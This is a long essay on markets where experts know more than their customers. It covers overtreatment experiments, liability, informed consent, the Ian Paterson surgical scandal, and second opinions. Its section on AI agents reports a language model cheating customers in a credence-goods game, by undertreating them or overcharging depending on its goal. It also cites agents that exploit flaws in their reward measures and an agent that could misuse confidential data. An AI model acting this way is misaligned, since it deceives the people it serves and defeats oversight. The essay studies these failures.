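Liability worked about as well as the theory predicted, but verifiability achieved almost nothing, partly because sellers set equal margins on the two treatments only about 4% of the time. They most often charged 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the thorough one. These prices look fair because they would split the gains evenly between an honest seller and the customer, but they give the seller twice as much profit on the cheap treatment.

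Even sellers who posted equal margins overtreated in 40% of cases, although they gained nothing by it. Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck later explained this in *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods*. When a seller earns the same either way, his choice of treatment depends on his attitude to the customer. A kind seller gives the right treatment, but a spiteful or envious one can cost the customer 4 at no cost to himself. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that fewer than a quarter of the sellers in that study behaved as the standard theory assumes.

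Without any protection in place, more than a quarter of sellers gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds, and roughly as many always gave the cheap treatment and charged for the thorough one. Customers earned 1.00 per round on average, less than the 1.6 they would have collected by staying out of the market. Under liability they earned 2.12, even though sellers usually overcharged them and the average price rose from 7.08 to 7.77.

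Reputation helped a little when customers had no other protection. Trade rose from 45% to 63% and overcharging fell from 88% to 62%, but sellers undertreated about as often as before. Competition cut prices by about two units and greatly increased trade. Combined with liability, it more than doubled customers' earnings, to 4.56. Without liability or verifiability, undertreatment rose from 53% to 73% under competition, though the difference was not statistically significant.

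The liability in this experiment was also much stronger than any court can provide. The software didn't let a liable seller choose the cheap treatment for a major problem, so nobody had to notice a failure, prove whose fault it was or wait for a judge. The 84% is best read as what perfect enforcement could achieve.

### Insurance, free choice and cheap prices

Doctors know that patients often don't pay their own bills. In *Medical Insurance and Free Choice of Physician Shape Patient Overtreatment*, Huck, Lünser and colleagues (2014) set up 28 markets, each with three physicians and five patients. They fixed prices so that physicians earned more from the severe treatment, and ruled out undertreatment. In some markets, all the patients shared the extra cost of severe treatment, as they would with insurance. In others, patients could choose their physician.

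Insurance made patients consult more often and physicians overtreat more often. Free choice of physician cut overtreatment by about two thirds without insurance and by half with it. Patients never learned whether they had needed the treatment they got, but they could see which physicians had given them the mild treatment before, and a physician who passes up the more profitable treatment is probably honest. Markets with both insurance and free choice solved the most medical problems and spent the most money.

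Real repair shops also charge more when an insurer pays. In a field experiment in Austria by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, summarised by Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, the average computer repair bill was about €70. It rose by more than 80%, to over €125, when the customer mentioned that an insurer would pay, mainly because shops replaced parts unnecessarily and billed for too many hours. In a similar experiment in Athens, taxi drivers overcharged 37% of passengers who said they would get the fare back, compared with 20% of the others. When an insurer or employer pays the bill, the competence gap therefore costs more unless the payer also checks the work.

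Low prices can make experts less honest as well. *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2013) compared fixed prices with prices that sellers set themselves, using the same costs as Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, with no liability or verifiability. Sellers undertreated and overcharged customers more often when they competed on price. Those who had undertreated customers cut their prices afterwards, and customers went back to them more readily than under fixed prices.

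A rough calculation shows why thin margins weaken reputation as a deterrent. A seller who undertreats a major problem saves 4. At prices of 6 and 8, he earns 3 per visit on average from honest treatment, so cheating leaves him worse off if he loses two future visits as a result. At prices of 3 and 7, he earns only 1 per visit from honest treatment, so he would have to lose more than four visits to be worse off.

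More information didn't reliably solve the problem. When Mimra and colleagues let customers see how sellers had treated other customers as well, overcharging under price competition went up. Field studies of competition have had mixed results. *How does market competition affect supplier-induced demand?* cites data from Taiwan in which doctors provided less unneeded care when there were more specialists in their field. It also cites data from Japan in which hospitals did more MRI scans when more of their neighbours owned scanners, apparently to recover the cost of the machines.

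### What somebody has to be able to observe

A principal who can't judge the work can still change how the expert is paid. Whether this helps depends on what she, or a court acting for her, can observe.

**Flat fees.** A salary, or a fixed fee per patient, removes the financial reward for doing more, whether or not more is needed. In a laboratory experiment with medical students that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe, participants tended to overtreat when they earned a fee for each service and to undertreat when they earned a fixed sum per patient. A flat fee therefore suits work where customers can notice neglect. A driver notices that the car still leaks, but a patient may not find out for years that her doctor skipped a test. Money isn't the only motive. Another experiment in their survey found that doctors' wish to do right by patients mattered most, and raised the worry that some payment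 schemes weaken it.

**Separating diagnosis from treatment.** If one doctor diagnoses and another treats, the first gains nothing by recommending too much, provided the principal can rule out kickbacks between them. Separation makes most sense when the two jobs have little in common, as with prescribing and selling drugs. The jobs are harder to separate in surgery and in car repair, where a mechanic who has taken an engine apart to find the fault has already done much of the repair. In an experiment by Greiner and colleagues, separation reduced overtreatment by 26% but increased undertreatment by 19%, so the overall gain was only about 5% and not statistically significant.

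One problem is that the diagnosing doctor no longer has much reason to take care. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer explain a contract that Bester and Dahm devised to deal with this. Suppose the patient pays 6 in total for the cheap treatment. If she reports that it worked, each doctor gets 3. If she reports that it failed, the diagnosing doctor gets 1, and the treating doctor gets 5 but must provide the thorough treatment free. This gives the diagnosing doctor a reason to get the diagnosis right, and the patient pays the same whatever she reports. Nobody else has to verify her report, although everyone must be able to see which treatment she received.

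**Liability.** To hold an expert liable, a court has to establish that the work failed and that the expert was to blame. A court can often do this when a repaired car won't start on the day the owner collects it. It is harder a month later, because bad driving or an unrelated fault may have caused the breakdown. It is harder still in medicine, because some diseases have no adequate treatment and good treatment sometimes fails. If surgeons had to pay for every complication, they would have the same reason to avoid sick patients as surgeons whose death rates are published. A duty to cure the patient also doesn't deter needless surgery, since a patient who was never ill will be well afterwards unless there are complications.

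A regulator can check that a surgeon is qualified, but Ian Paterson was qualified and still performed needless operations. A licence affects a surgeon's motives mainly because he could lose it, and that threat works only if the regulator can get evidence of misconduct. A regulator or insurer with records on thousands of patients can see when one surgeon operates far more often than his colleagues on similar patients. This doesn't prove overtreatment, but it is a reason to examine his files.

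Reputation can keep experts honest only if customers can observe something that honest experts do more often than dishonest ones. In a field experiment by Schneider that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer discuss, a customer took a car to garages and said either that he was new in town and wanted a regular mechanic or that he was about to move away. The prospect of repeat business cut the average diagnosis fee by about 37% but had no detectable effect on the repairs. The mechanics apparently competed on the part of the service that the customer could judge. Online ratings did improve outcomes in a later field experiment on computer repairs, so the evidence against reputation isn't conclusive.

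Concern for reputation can even discourage honesty. A mechanic who happens to have replaced the engines in the last two cars he repaired may hesitate to replace a third that needs replacing, because people will think he replaces everybody's engine.

### Do these levers reach AI systems?

The fee for an AI system's advice goes to the company that sells the advice, so liability, commissions and lost customers affect that company much as they affect a garage. The system acts on the goals its training and instructions have given it, so a fine changes its behaviour only if the company responds by changing the training or the instructions.

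Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds that the law and economics of agency describe many of the problems with AI agents well. These include the competence gap and instructions that leave too much open. In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform, without saying which products it may sell or how it may market them. With human agents, the law fills such gaps with a duty of loyalty, so the principal doesn't have to forbid every betrayal in advance. An AI agent can fail that standard without being greedy, for instance by using a customer's confidential information to train its developer's next model.

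The remedies carry over less well. Bonuses and fines work on people who want money. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that programming an AI system to want money too would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to solve. Many failures also have nothing to do with motives, so incentives won't prevent them. For example, a customer service agent may give the wrong answer about an unfamiliar policy because it can't work out the right one.

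Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson were similarly cautious in 2020 after reviewing what economists' principal-agent models could say about AI risk. They found that the models rarely include an agent more intelligent than its principal, and that their results depend heavily on their assumptions. The credence-goods experiments share the first limitation. Their customers can't diagnose the problem, but they know every treatment on offer, what each one costs and every way the seller could cheat. Someone who hands a long task to an AI agent may not be able to list the ways it could go wrong.

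Language models have nevertheless played the seller in these experiments. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, in the same kind of market. When models played both sides, every customer bought if sellers were liable and none bought otherwise. Human customers with no protection were less willing to approach an AI seller (44% to 50%) than a human one (66%). Under liability, 77% to 78% approached a seller of either kind.

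Erlei instructed the model to maximise its own side's earnings and showed it 300 records of human customers' choices. When treatment was verifiable, the model posted prices of 4 and 8, which gave it a margin of 2 on either treatment. Customers trusted those prices as much as they trusted human sellers. The model gave every customer the cheap treatment, although it would have earned just as much by treating them properly. Customers ended up with less than if they had stayed out of the market.

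This doesn't show that language models are greedy, since Erlei had told the model to care only about its own side's payoff. In the runs between models, it also cheated when it had no stated goal, but it was playing a game with instructions to find a strategy, and newer models may behave differently. The effect of changing the goal is more informative, because two goals that sound benevolent each left customers open to a different kind of cheating. When Erlei told the model to maximise the total payoff of both sides, it treated customers honestly even without liability. Under liability it overcharged them 92% of the time, which is consistent with its instructions because overcharging leaves the total unchanged. A model told to care about fairness charged the honest price in 98% of cases under liability, but undertreated about half the customers with major problems when verifiability was their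 only protection.

In another experiment, human sellers could hand their decisions to the model and choose its goal. Many chose to maximise the total payoff, and many others chose self-interest. When customers could see the choice, they favoured sellers with the more generous goal, and the market did very well even without liability. When the choice was hidden, the gains disappeared. A human surgeon can't publish his motives in a form that patients can check, so being able to show customers the goal would be an advantage of AI experts. But customers in the experiment could rely on the goal they saw because the experimenter guaranteed it. Erlei notes that in an ordinary market, a company's statement about its system's goals may not be credible unless regulators enforce it.

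A written instruction is also much easier to disclose than a goal acquired in training. Kolt cites research in which more capable agents often exploited flaws in the measure used to reward them, so they scored higher but did worse at what the designers wanted. A developer who rewarded a repair adviser for customer satisfaction would reward it for every needless new cooler that left a customer happy. Liability might give the developer a strong reason to stop this, but the developer would have to find out which of those customers had only needed a gasket before it could train the adviser differently.

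## Consenting to a plan you only partly understand

Any surgeon needs the patient's informed consent before operating. This means that an adult of sound mind must agree to the treatment after learning its main risks and the alternatives. The patient usually listens to an explanation and signs a form, but her signature doesn't settle where to cut or which instruments to use.

### What the patient decides

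Suppose a treatment is meant to cure or prevent some problem. Let r be the chance that the patient has the problem or will get it, G what she gains from the treatment if so, and T the toll that the treatment takes on her in any case. She should accept if

r × G > T

The surgeon knows far more than the patient does about r. He can also tell her how often the treatment works and how long recovery takes, but she, like the singer, is the better judge of how much G and T matter to her.

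The UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) concerned an obstetrician who weighed a risk on her patient's behalf without telling her about it. Nadine Montgomery was diabetic, just over five feet tall and expecting a large baby. Diabetic mothers had a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the pelvis. Staff can usually free the baby, but it is an emergency for the mother as well, and in rare cases the baby suffers nerve damage or loses oxygen. The obstetrician testified that grave injury was very unlikely, that most women who heard of the risk would ask for a caesarean, and that this wasn't in their interests. Mrs Montgomery had said more than once that she feared the baby was too big, and she would have got a caesarean if she had asked for one. Her son's shoulder got stuck during the birth, and he has cerebral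 palsy.

If the risk of an obstructed birth is about 10%, a planned caesarean makes sense for a woman who thinks an obstructed birth is more than ten times as bad as the caesarean. Women disagree about this, and an obstetrician's training doesn't enable them to settle who is right.

Under the earlier law, a doctor could leave out a risk if a responsible body of medical opinion accepted the omission. The doctor had to answer specific questions, but the Scottish courts held that Mrs Montgomery had only expressed concern. The duty to answer questions gave the least help to patients who knew the least compared with their doctors, because a patient who has never heard of shoulder dystocia cannot ask about it.

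The Supreme Court instead required doctors to take reasonable care that patients know of any material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The second condition protects the singer even if most patients wouldn't mind a slightly rougher voice. Doctors may withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health, and they needn't press it on someone who doesn't want it. The court also said that a doctor does not fulfil this duty to a patient by "routinely demanding her signature on a consent form".

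It is still up to doctors to work out which risks an operation carries. Mrs Montgomery's obstetrician also made a mistake in doing this. The obstetrician would have offered a caesarean if she had expected the baby to weigh more than 4 kg. She estimated 3.9 kg, but for a date five days before the planned birth, and she ignored the scan's 10% margin of error. The baby weighed 4.25 kg. No patient could be expected to find that mistake, but one who knew about the risk could have avoided the consequences by choosing a caesarean.

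### What patients understand

Researchers usually measure understanding with a questionnaire after the patient has signed the consent form. *Role of procedure-specific consent forms in clinical practice*, a 2024 systematic review, covers several surgical studies. Patients given a standard form scored 57% on their understanding of one knee operation and 58% on another. In an American study of gallbladder and hernia surgery, patients who went through the hospital's usual consent process scored 50% on risks, benefits and alternatives.

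Many patients can't name their operation. Kurt, Ucar and Atac (2016), in *Quality of an Informed Consent Prior to a Surgical Intervention?*, questioned 400 patients at a Turkish hospital on the third day after surgery. While 78% knew the name of their disease, only 25.7% knew the name of their operation. Some of the others may still have known what the surgeon did, since a patient can know that her gallbladder was removed without knowing the word "cholecystectomy".

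There is also a good deal of research on people who consent to clinical trials. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reviewed 14 such studies. The share of people who answered correctly about risks or side effects varied enormously:

| Participants | When researchers asked | Correct on risks or side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria vaccine trial, Mali | Within 2 days | 7% |
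| Cancer patients, United States | After 60 days on average | 20% |
| Rheumatology patients, United States | After 7–28 days | 30% |
| Parents in an infectious disease study, South Africa | Within an hour | 79% |
| Infectious disease study, Botswana | Within 30 days | 87–94% |

Forgetting can't explain all of this, since the group in Mali did worst after two days at most. The kind of question probably matters, since the Botswana study used true/false items and someone guessing would get about half of them right. Being able to find the information matters too. In an Italian study that let patients consult the form, about 97% of those who found the relevant passage understood the benefits, compared with about 35% of those who didn't.

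More than 30% of the American cancer patients didn't know that alternative treatments were available. This reduces a patient's control more than forgetting a complication rate does, because a patient who thinks there is only one treatment doesn't know she has a choice.

Pietrzykowski and Smilowska suspect that ordinary patients understand even less than clinical trial participants, because doctors running trials may explain more thoroughly. They didn't test this, but they cite an earlier review of surgery and trials in which only about half of participants properly understood what they had agreed to.

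Tests given long after consent may underestimate what people understood at the time. In *Patient and Proxy Recall After Providing Written or Oral Informed Consent*, a study of patients with a median age of 83, about a third of the patients and relatives who had given consent didn't know 30 days later that the patient was in a trial. Some of them may have made a sensible decision and then forgotten it. Scores are also higher when the task is easier. In *Understanding Informed Consent*, a 2026 Romanian study, people averaged 6.81 out of 8 on questions about a standard scenario.

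Asking patients whether they understood is a poor substitute for testing them. In an Argentine study reviewed by Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 51% of patients rated their knowledge as high, but only 14% scored high on the test. *Any progress in informed consenting for cancer treatment?* similarly reports that patients felt well informed although many couldn't state their diagnosis or the aim of their treatment. *Video‐Assisted Versus Conventional Surgical Informed Consent in Visceral Surgery* tested adding videos to consent for abdominal surgery, but patients with and without the video rated their understanding close to the maximum, which left almost no room for the ratings to show an improvement.

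### What helps

The best-tested remedy is the decision aid, a leaflet, video or website that sets out the options and often helps people work out what matters to them. *The Meaning of Screening* (2026) summarises the latest Cochrane review of these aids, published in 2024, which pooled 209 randomised trials with more than 107,000 participants. Aids raised knowledge by 12 points on a 100-point scale and nearly doubled the share of people who judged their risks accurately (a ratio of 1.94). At that ratio, if 30% of patients would judge their risks accurately without an aid, about 58% would with one. Aids that included exercises on personal values also made people more likely to choose in line with those values, the closest measure of control in this research. The review found no evidence of harm, such as more anxiety or regret.

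Forms written for a specific operation also look promising. In the knee study, they raised scores from 57% and 58% to 81% and 82%, but that was a quality-improvement project at a single centre. In a small randomised trial on prostate surgery, patients given a specific form predicted the risk of another operation more accurately than patients given the general form, but they understood their chances of improvement no better.

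A surgeon can also ask the patient to explain the plan in her own words. This tests her understanding while there is still time to correct it, and it doesn't rely on her impression of how much she took in.

AI systems can make consent forms easier to read. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, an October 2026 review, GPT-4 cut the median reading level of forms from 15 American medical centres from university level (grade 13.9) to that of a 14-year-old (grade 8.9). In *Quality of Conventional versus Artificial Intelligence Oral Surgery Consent Forms* (2026), AI-written forms were better and more readable than those on the web, though still too difficult for many patients.

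But simpler wording can lose information. *Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language* (2025) used ChatGPT-4o to simplify liver surgery forms from seven Korean hospitals. The forms became more readable, but liver surgeons rated the descriptions of risk lower after the edits, according to the October 2026 review. None of the studies of AI-edited documents in that review showed that patients understood more or made better decisions. Newer models would probably write better forms, but those forms would still need to be tested on patients.

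### Ian Paterson's patients

Ian Paterson's patients also signed consent forms. The Paterson Inquiry's *Report of the Independent Inquiry into the Issues raised by Paterson* (2020) draws on evidence from 211 patients or their relatives, about a third of whom described unnecessary treatment. Paterson told one woman that she had breast cancer and needed it removed urgently. She woke to find he had removed three quarters of her breast, and years later doctors told her she had never had cancer.

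Paterson had told her that r in the inequality was 1 when it was 0. Almost anyone who believed that would agree to an operation, whether they had understood every word of the form or hadn't read it.

About another third described incomplete breast surgery. Many had what Paterson called a cleavage-sparing mastectomy, which left behind breast tissue that a normal mastectomy removes. The Association of Breast Surgery told the inquiry that this was not a recognised operation. About half of the women who had it didn't find out until the hospital recalled them, so they had not consented to the operation they received.

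Several other checks should have caught Paterson. Before surgery, patients were supposed to have an examination, imaging and a biopsy, but about a dozen said their testing was incomplete, mostly because they had no biopsy. He told one of them that "no woman should live with a breast lump". Specialists also discussed cases in team meetings, but they relied on his own account of his work. When they asked whether a patient could have further surgery, he would tell them that he had removed all the breast tissue and only fat was left.

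Breast care nurses might have warned patients, but they accepted Paterson's assurances even though these contradicted their training, according to *Review on unregulated mastectomy practices reveals focus on surgeon not patients*, a summary by the law firm Anthony Collins of a review for the NHS trust that employed him. Family doctors might also have warned patients, but when one woman asked hers whether to get a second opinion, she was told that Paterson was renowned. Another woman insisted on a second opinion and was given a hospital appointment with Paterson again.

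Some colleagues did act. According to the *Kennedy Report*, Professor Sir Ian Kennedy's review for the trust, a clinician audited 100 patients in late 2003, and the results raised doubts about Paterson's competence. A senior colleague investigated and made recommendations in January 2004. According to Anthony Collins' summary, managers did not respond effectively until December 2007, and then not firmly enough. Kennedy told the inquiry that he thought Paterson had performed 42 more cleavage-sparing mastectomies after being told to stop. Some staff kept quiet because they had seen colleagues complain without effect or come under investigation themselves.

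The managers had overlooked an easier question, which was whether the patients had consented. The Independent's *Hundreds of breast cancer patients kept in the dark by hospital trust* reports Kennedy's finding that managers became obsessed with data on whether the operations made cancer more likely to return. Such data take years to collect and require an expert to interpret. But the women had never agreed to a partial mastectomy, and Kennedy thought this alone gave managers grounds to intervene from the start. A manager with no surgical training could have asked patients what they had agreed to and compared their answers with what the surgeon did. Clinicians had mentioned the lack of consent in 2003 and an outside expert did so in 2007, but senior managers didn't formally raise it until mid-2011, according to a later report in The Independent.

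His employers finally stopped him. The trust, which had replaced its leadership at the end of 2010, suspended him in 2011. Spire, the company that ran the private hospitals where he worked, followed later that year. Verita, a consultancy that reviewed Spire's hospitals, notes that the General Medical Council, the regulator of British doctors, restricted his breast practice in July 2011. The council struck him off only in 2017, the year of his conviction.

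Inquests into deaths among Paterson's patients were still under way in March 2026, according to Church Court Chambers' *Caroline Skeet and Emma Richards instructed in Ian Paterson inquests* (2026). 2 Hare Court (2025), a barristers' chambers, describes 62 inquests, with later hearings to examine the wider failures. The number had reached 65 by October 2025, when the BBC's *Paterson delay 'likely' caused earlier cancer death* covered the case of Jenny Lloyd-Faux. Paterson had discharged her in 2000 without a biopsy, and experts thought the resulting delay of about 44 weeks had probably shortened her life. Consent couldn't have protected her, because a patient can't refuse or compare a treatment that nobody offers. Other inquests have cleared Paterson of blame. The Independent reports that one woman died of natural causes after excellent care, and that another surgeon had probably operated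 on her.

Regulators told the inquiry that their improvements would identify another Paterson, while clinicians thought something similar could happen again. In September 2026, IBTimes UK's *NHS Trust Admits 20 Women Had Unnecessary Mastectomies After Breast Cancer Failures* reported on a different trust, in County Durham and Darlington. Twenty more women had lost a breast unnecessarily, even though consent is compulsory. This doesn't mean that a surgeon there deceived anyone.

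### Ritual or safeguard?

Critics regard consent as a ritual that protects the hospital, and some hospitals fit that description well. In *Adequacy of Informed Consent in Elective Surgical Procedures*, a study of 221 patients in Navi Mumbai, 99% had a consent form on file but only 41% had heard about possible complications. *An Audit of Preoperative Informed Consent in Surgical Patients* covered 50 patients in Lahore and found that in no case had the patient's own surgeon obtained the consent. At the hospital in *Perceptions and practices regarding the process of obtaining informed consent*, relatives signed 85% of the forms. These are single hospitals, but the complaint about paperwork extends to research. Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, call research consent forms long, legalistic and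 failing. When practically everyone signs, a signature is also weak evidence of what the signer wants. AI agents that keep asking their users for approval have the same problem.

Defenders reply that consent protects the patient's own aims, which are what she knows best. The best evidence for this comes from Mrs Montgomery's obstetrician, who kept quiet because she expected patients to choose differently if they knew. If she was right, telling them would have changed what happened, so their consent would have been more than a formality. The decision-aid trials also suggest that better information helps people choose what they value.

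The low comprehension scores support the critics' view of how hospitals obtain consent, but they are weaker evidence against consent itself. Many of the questions cover topics such as placebos and randomisation, and a patient can fail those and still know that she would rather keep her voice than lower her risk of recurrence. The Paterson case is more damaging to the defenders, because even perfect comprehension would not have protected his patients. They had real control over G and T at most, and only nominal control over r, since they would have signed whether or not he was telling the truth.

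The Supreme Court considered practical objections, including that doctors lack time for these conversations and that some patients would rather just trust their doctors. It answered that hurried doctors most need a legal duty to stop and talk, and that patients may decline the information. It also said that respect for patients' dignity requires these conversations, an argument that doesn't depend on how well patients score on comprehension tests.

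### Questions a patient can use

A patient can get more out of the conversation by asking questions that she can act on without surgical training:

- What happens if I wait, or do nothing? If waiting is safe, she has time to check everything else.
- What are the alternatives, and what sort of patient would you recommend them to? She may recognise herself in the description.
- Out of 100 people like me, how many have the complication I'm most afraid of, and what is life like for them afterwards?
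- Would your advice change if I cared more about my voice than about recurrence? If nothing she could care about would change it, she should ask why.
- What did the biopsy show, and may I have a copy of the report? One woman whom Paterson had told about pre-cancerous cells later learned that her notes didn't mention any. A written report can be wrong, but she can take it to a surgeon he didn't choose.
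- What is the operation called, what will you remove, what will you leave, and who will do it? She can write down the answers and compare them with the operation record afterwards.
- This is what I think you're going to do, and why. What have I got wrong?

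## Getting a second opinion

A patient who can't judge a surgeon's diagnosis can ask another surgeon to judge it. Ian Paterson's patients consented based on a diagnosis that only another expert could have corrected. An independent surgeon who looked at the biopsy might have told some of them they didn't have cancer.

A second expert may catch an honest mistake, and the prospect of a second opinion may discourage a dishonest expert from cheating. But a patient whose doctors disagree has to choose between them, though she consulted them because she couldn't judge the matter herself. A doctor interviewed for *Physicians' Perspectives on the Implementation of the Second Opinion Directive in Germany* said that in such cases "the patient cannot judge who is right".

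### How often two experts make the same mistake

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient needs an operation, and suppose that each of two experts gets it wrong with probability p. Let X be 1 if the first expert is wrong and 0 if he is right, and define Y in the same way for the second. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is the covariance of X and Y divided by p(1 − p). The covariance is the probability that both are wrong minus p², so

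P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 10%, this gives:

| Correlation of errors, ρ | Both wrong | Experts disagree | Second expert catches the first's error | An answer they agree on is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 90% | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 13.5% | 67.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 45% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

A patient who hears the same advice twice can't tell from the agreement alone whether the second opinion was independent. One patient of the surgeon Ian Paterson asked for a second opinion and got another appointment with him, so she had no independent check on his advice.

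Experts who have never met can still be wrong on the same cases, because some cases are hard for everybody. Suppose one biopsy slide in five is hard, and pathologists misread half of the hard slides but none of the easy ones. Each pathologist is then wrong on 10% of slides. If two pathologists judge the hard slides independently, both will be wrong on 5% of all slides, rather than the 1% expected if their errors were uncorrelated. The correlation (ρ) between their errors is 0.44. Shared training or a shared faulty scan would push it higher.

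In *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation*, Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues (2016) used readings of 240 breast biopsies by 115 American pathologists to simulate having a second pathologist read every slide independently and a third settle disagreements. The share of wrong diagnoses fell from 24.7% to 18.1%, or to 14.3% if all the readers saw at least ten breast biopsies a week. These rates are higher than in ordinary practice because the researchers deliberately included many difficult slides. A diagnosis counted as wrong if it differed from the consensus of three specialists, who could have been mistaken themselves.

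Pathologists working alone misread only 3.9% of invasive cancers but 52.2% of slides with atypia (abnormal cells that aren't cancer). In a simulation, no strategy for getting second opinions brought the error rate for atypia below 34%. Most American laboratories with a policy on second opinions require them for new diagnoses of invasive cancer, but checking only those diagnoses made no statistically significant difference to overall accuracy in the simulation. These checks may still be worthwhile, since a mistaken diagnosis of invasive cancer can lead to drastic treatment.

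### Nine AI systems, two opinions

Someone who doubts an AI system's answer can ask another system in seconds. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much this helps by giving nine language models from seven developers 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. The models tended to err on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.39 between two models' errors.

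If k advisers are about equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, their votes are worth roughly

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent votes. For Kohli's nine models, this comes to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more models like these could never raise it above 1/ρ, which is about 2.6. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. Across three sets of questions, the models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, while the equivalent figures for human annotators were 4.0 to 5.8. The scoring may account for part of this gap, because the human majority defined the right answer.

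Research on other tasks also mostly finds that AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that majority voting across code written by twelve models achieved less than half of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so better models may make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common.

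In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the correct answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a user who can't judge the answers doesn't know which model to believe.

How much a second opinion helps also depends on the subject. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all the models failed on the same 5.2% of problems in a mathematics test, so no method of voting could have produced the right answers to those. On a graduate-level science test, at least one model correctly answered each of the 130 questions that could be compared. Many of the models in these studies are older than the best ones of late 2026. The studies also mostly counted votes,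 and two AIs arguing before a lay judge might give the judge more information on which to base a decision.

### What second doctors change

*Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (Van Such et al., 2017) compared the diagnoses of 286 patients before and after their referral from primary care to the Mayo Clinic. The final diagnosis was the same in 12% of cases, more precise in 66% and distinctly different in 21%. The last figure is not family doctors' overall rate of misdiagnosis, because they often refer people when they are unsure what is wrong, and the study treated the clinic's diagnosis as final.

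Patients who seek a second opinion on their own initiative tend to be better educated and better off, according to *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* (Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021), a review of 33 studies. Many of these patients doubted the first diagnosis or were unhappy with how the first doctor had explained it. The people with the largest competence gap therefore seem the least likely to get a second opinion. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026) cites a German survey in which 94% of breast cancer patients wanted a second opinion but only 20% knew they could have one.

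How often second doctors disagree with the first depends heavily on the problem and the clinic. *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine* reports that 13% of 173 patients at an internal medicine clinic in Utrecht got a new diagnosis. In the programme described in *Results of a patient-oriented second opinion program in Germany* (Weyerstraß, Prediger and colleagues, 2020), second doctors upheld only about a third of first recommendations, and most of the patients followed the second. Back surgery is especially contentious. In one study covered by *Second opinions for spinal surgery*, second doctors agreed with the diagnosis in 53% of cases, agreed that the patient needed surgery in 34%, and recommended the same operation in 16%. In another study, they agreed with the diagnosis in 96% of cases.

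Some of the larger figures are easy to misread. Greenfield and colleagues mention in their abstract a potential major impact on patients in up to 58% of cases. That figure comes from a Dutch study of 188 lung cancer patients, in which second doctors differed from first doctors on 91 points. Of those differences, 53 (58%) could have had a major impact, which is about 28 for every 100 patients.

A changed recommendation isn't necessarily a better one. All 33 studies were observational, none had a control group, and none looked for unintended consequences of second opinions. Nobody had worked out whether the opinions were worth their cost. Patients were usually very satisfied, but they can be satisfied with a kind doctor who is wrong. Comparison with treatment guidelines is somewhat better evidence. Jahanzeb describes a German study of breast and gynaecological cancers in which 35% of first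 consultations didn't follow the guidelines, and second opinions improved the treatment plan in 57% of cases.

Doctors who give second opinions also have their own motives. Dutch cancer specialists told researchers that they avoided mentioning minor disagreements to protect their relationships with the referring doctors. In an American study of prostate cancer, urologists recommended surgery to 71% of men at the first consultation and 91% at the second, including men with low-risk disease. Perhaps men who already wanted surgery sought out a surgeon, but a second urologist might also not give a neutral view of surgery.

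### Making the second opinion compulsory

A compulsory second opinion avoids the selection problem because it covers patients who would never have asked for one. Althabe and colleagues (2004) tested this policy in a randomised trial in Latin America, summarised in *Maternity service organisational interventions that aim to reduce caesarean section*. Requiring a second opinion before a caesarean lowered the caesarean rate by 1.9 percentage points relative to matched hospitals without the requirement (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 3.8).

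The reduction was only in unplanned caesareans. The trial found no significant effect on deaths, admissions to intensive care or women's satisfaction. So the policy apparently avoided some operations without obvious harm, although the effect was small for a rule that applied to every caesarean. A second doctor who shares the hospital's habits may make the same mistakes as the first.

Many health insurers require second opinions to cut costs, and American insurers have made them a condition of paying for certain operations. Greenfield and colleagues note that researchers have extensively studied whether compulsory programmes are cost-effective, but have not done the same for opinions patients seek themselves. Savings aren't evidence that patients got the right treatment, however. An insurer saves money when the second surgeon advises against operating, so a surgeon it chooses and pays may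 lean towards that advice, just as one who earns a fee for each operation may lean towards operating. Counting rejected operations can also underestimate a programme's effect, because surgeons may stop proposing operations they expect a colleague to reject.

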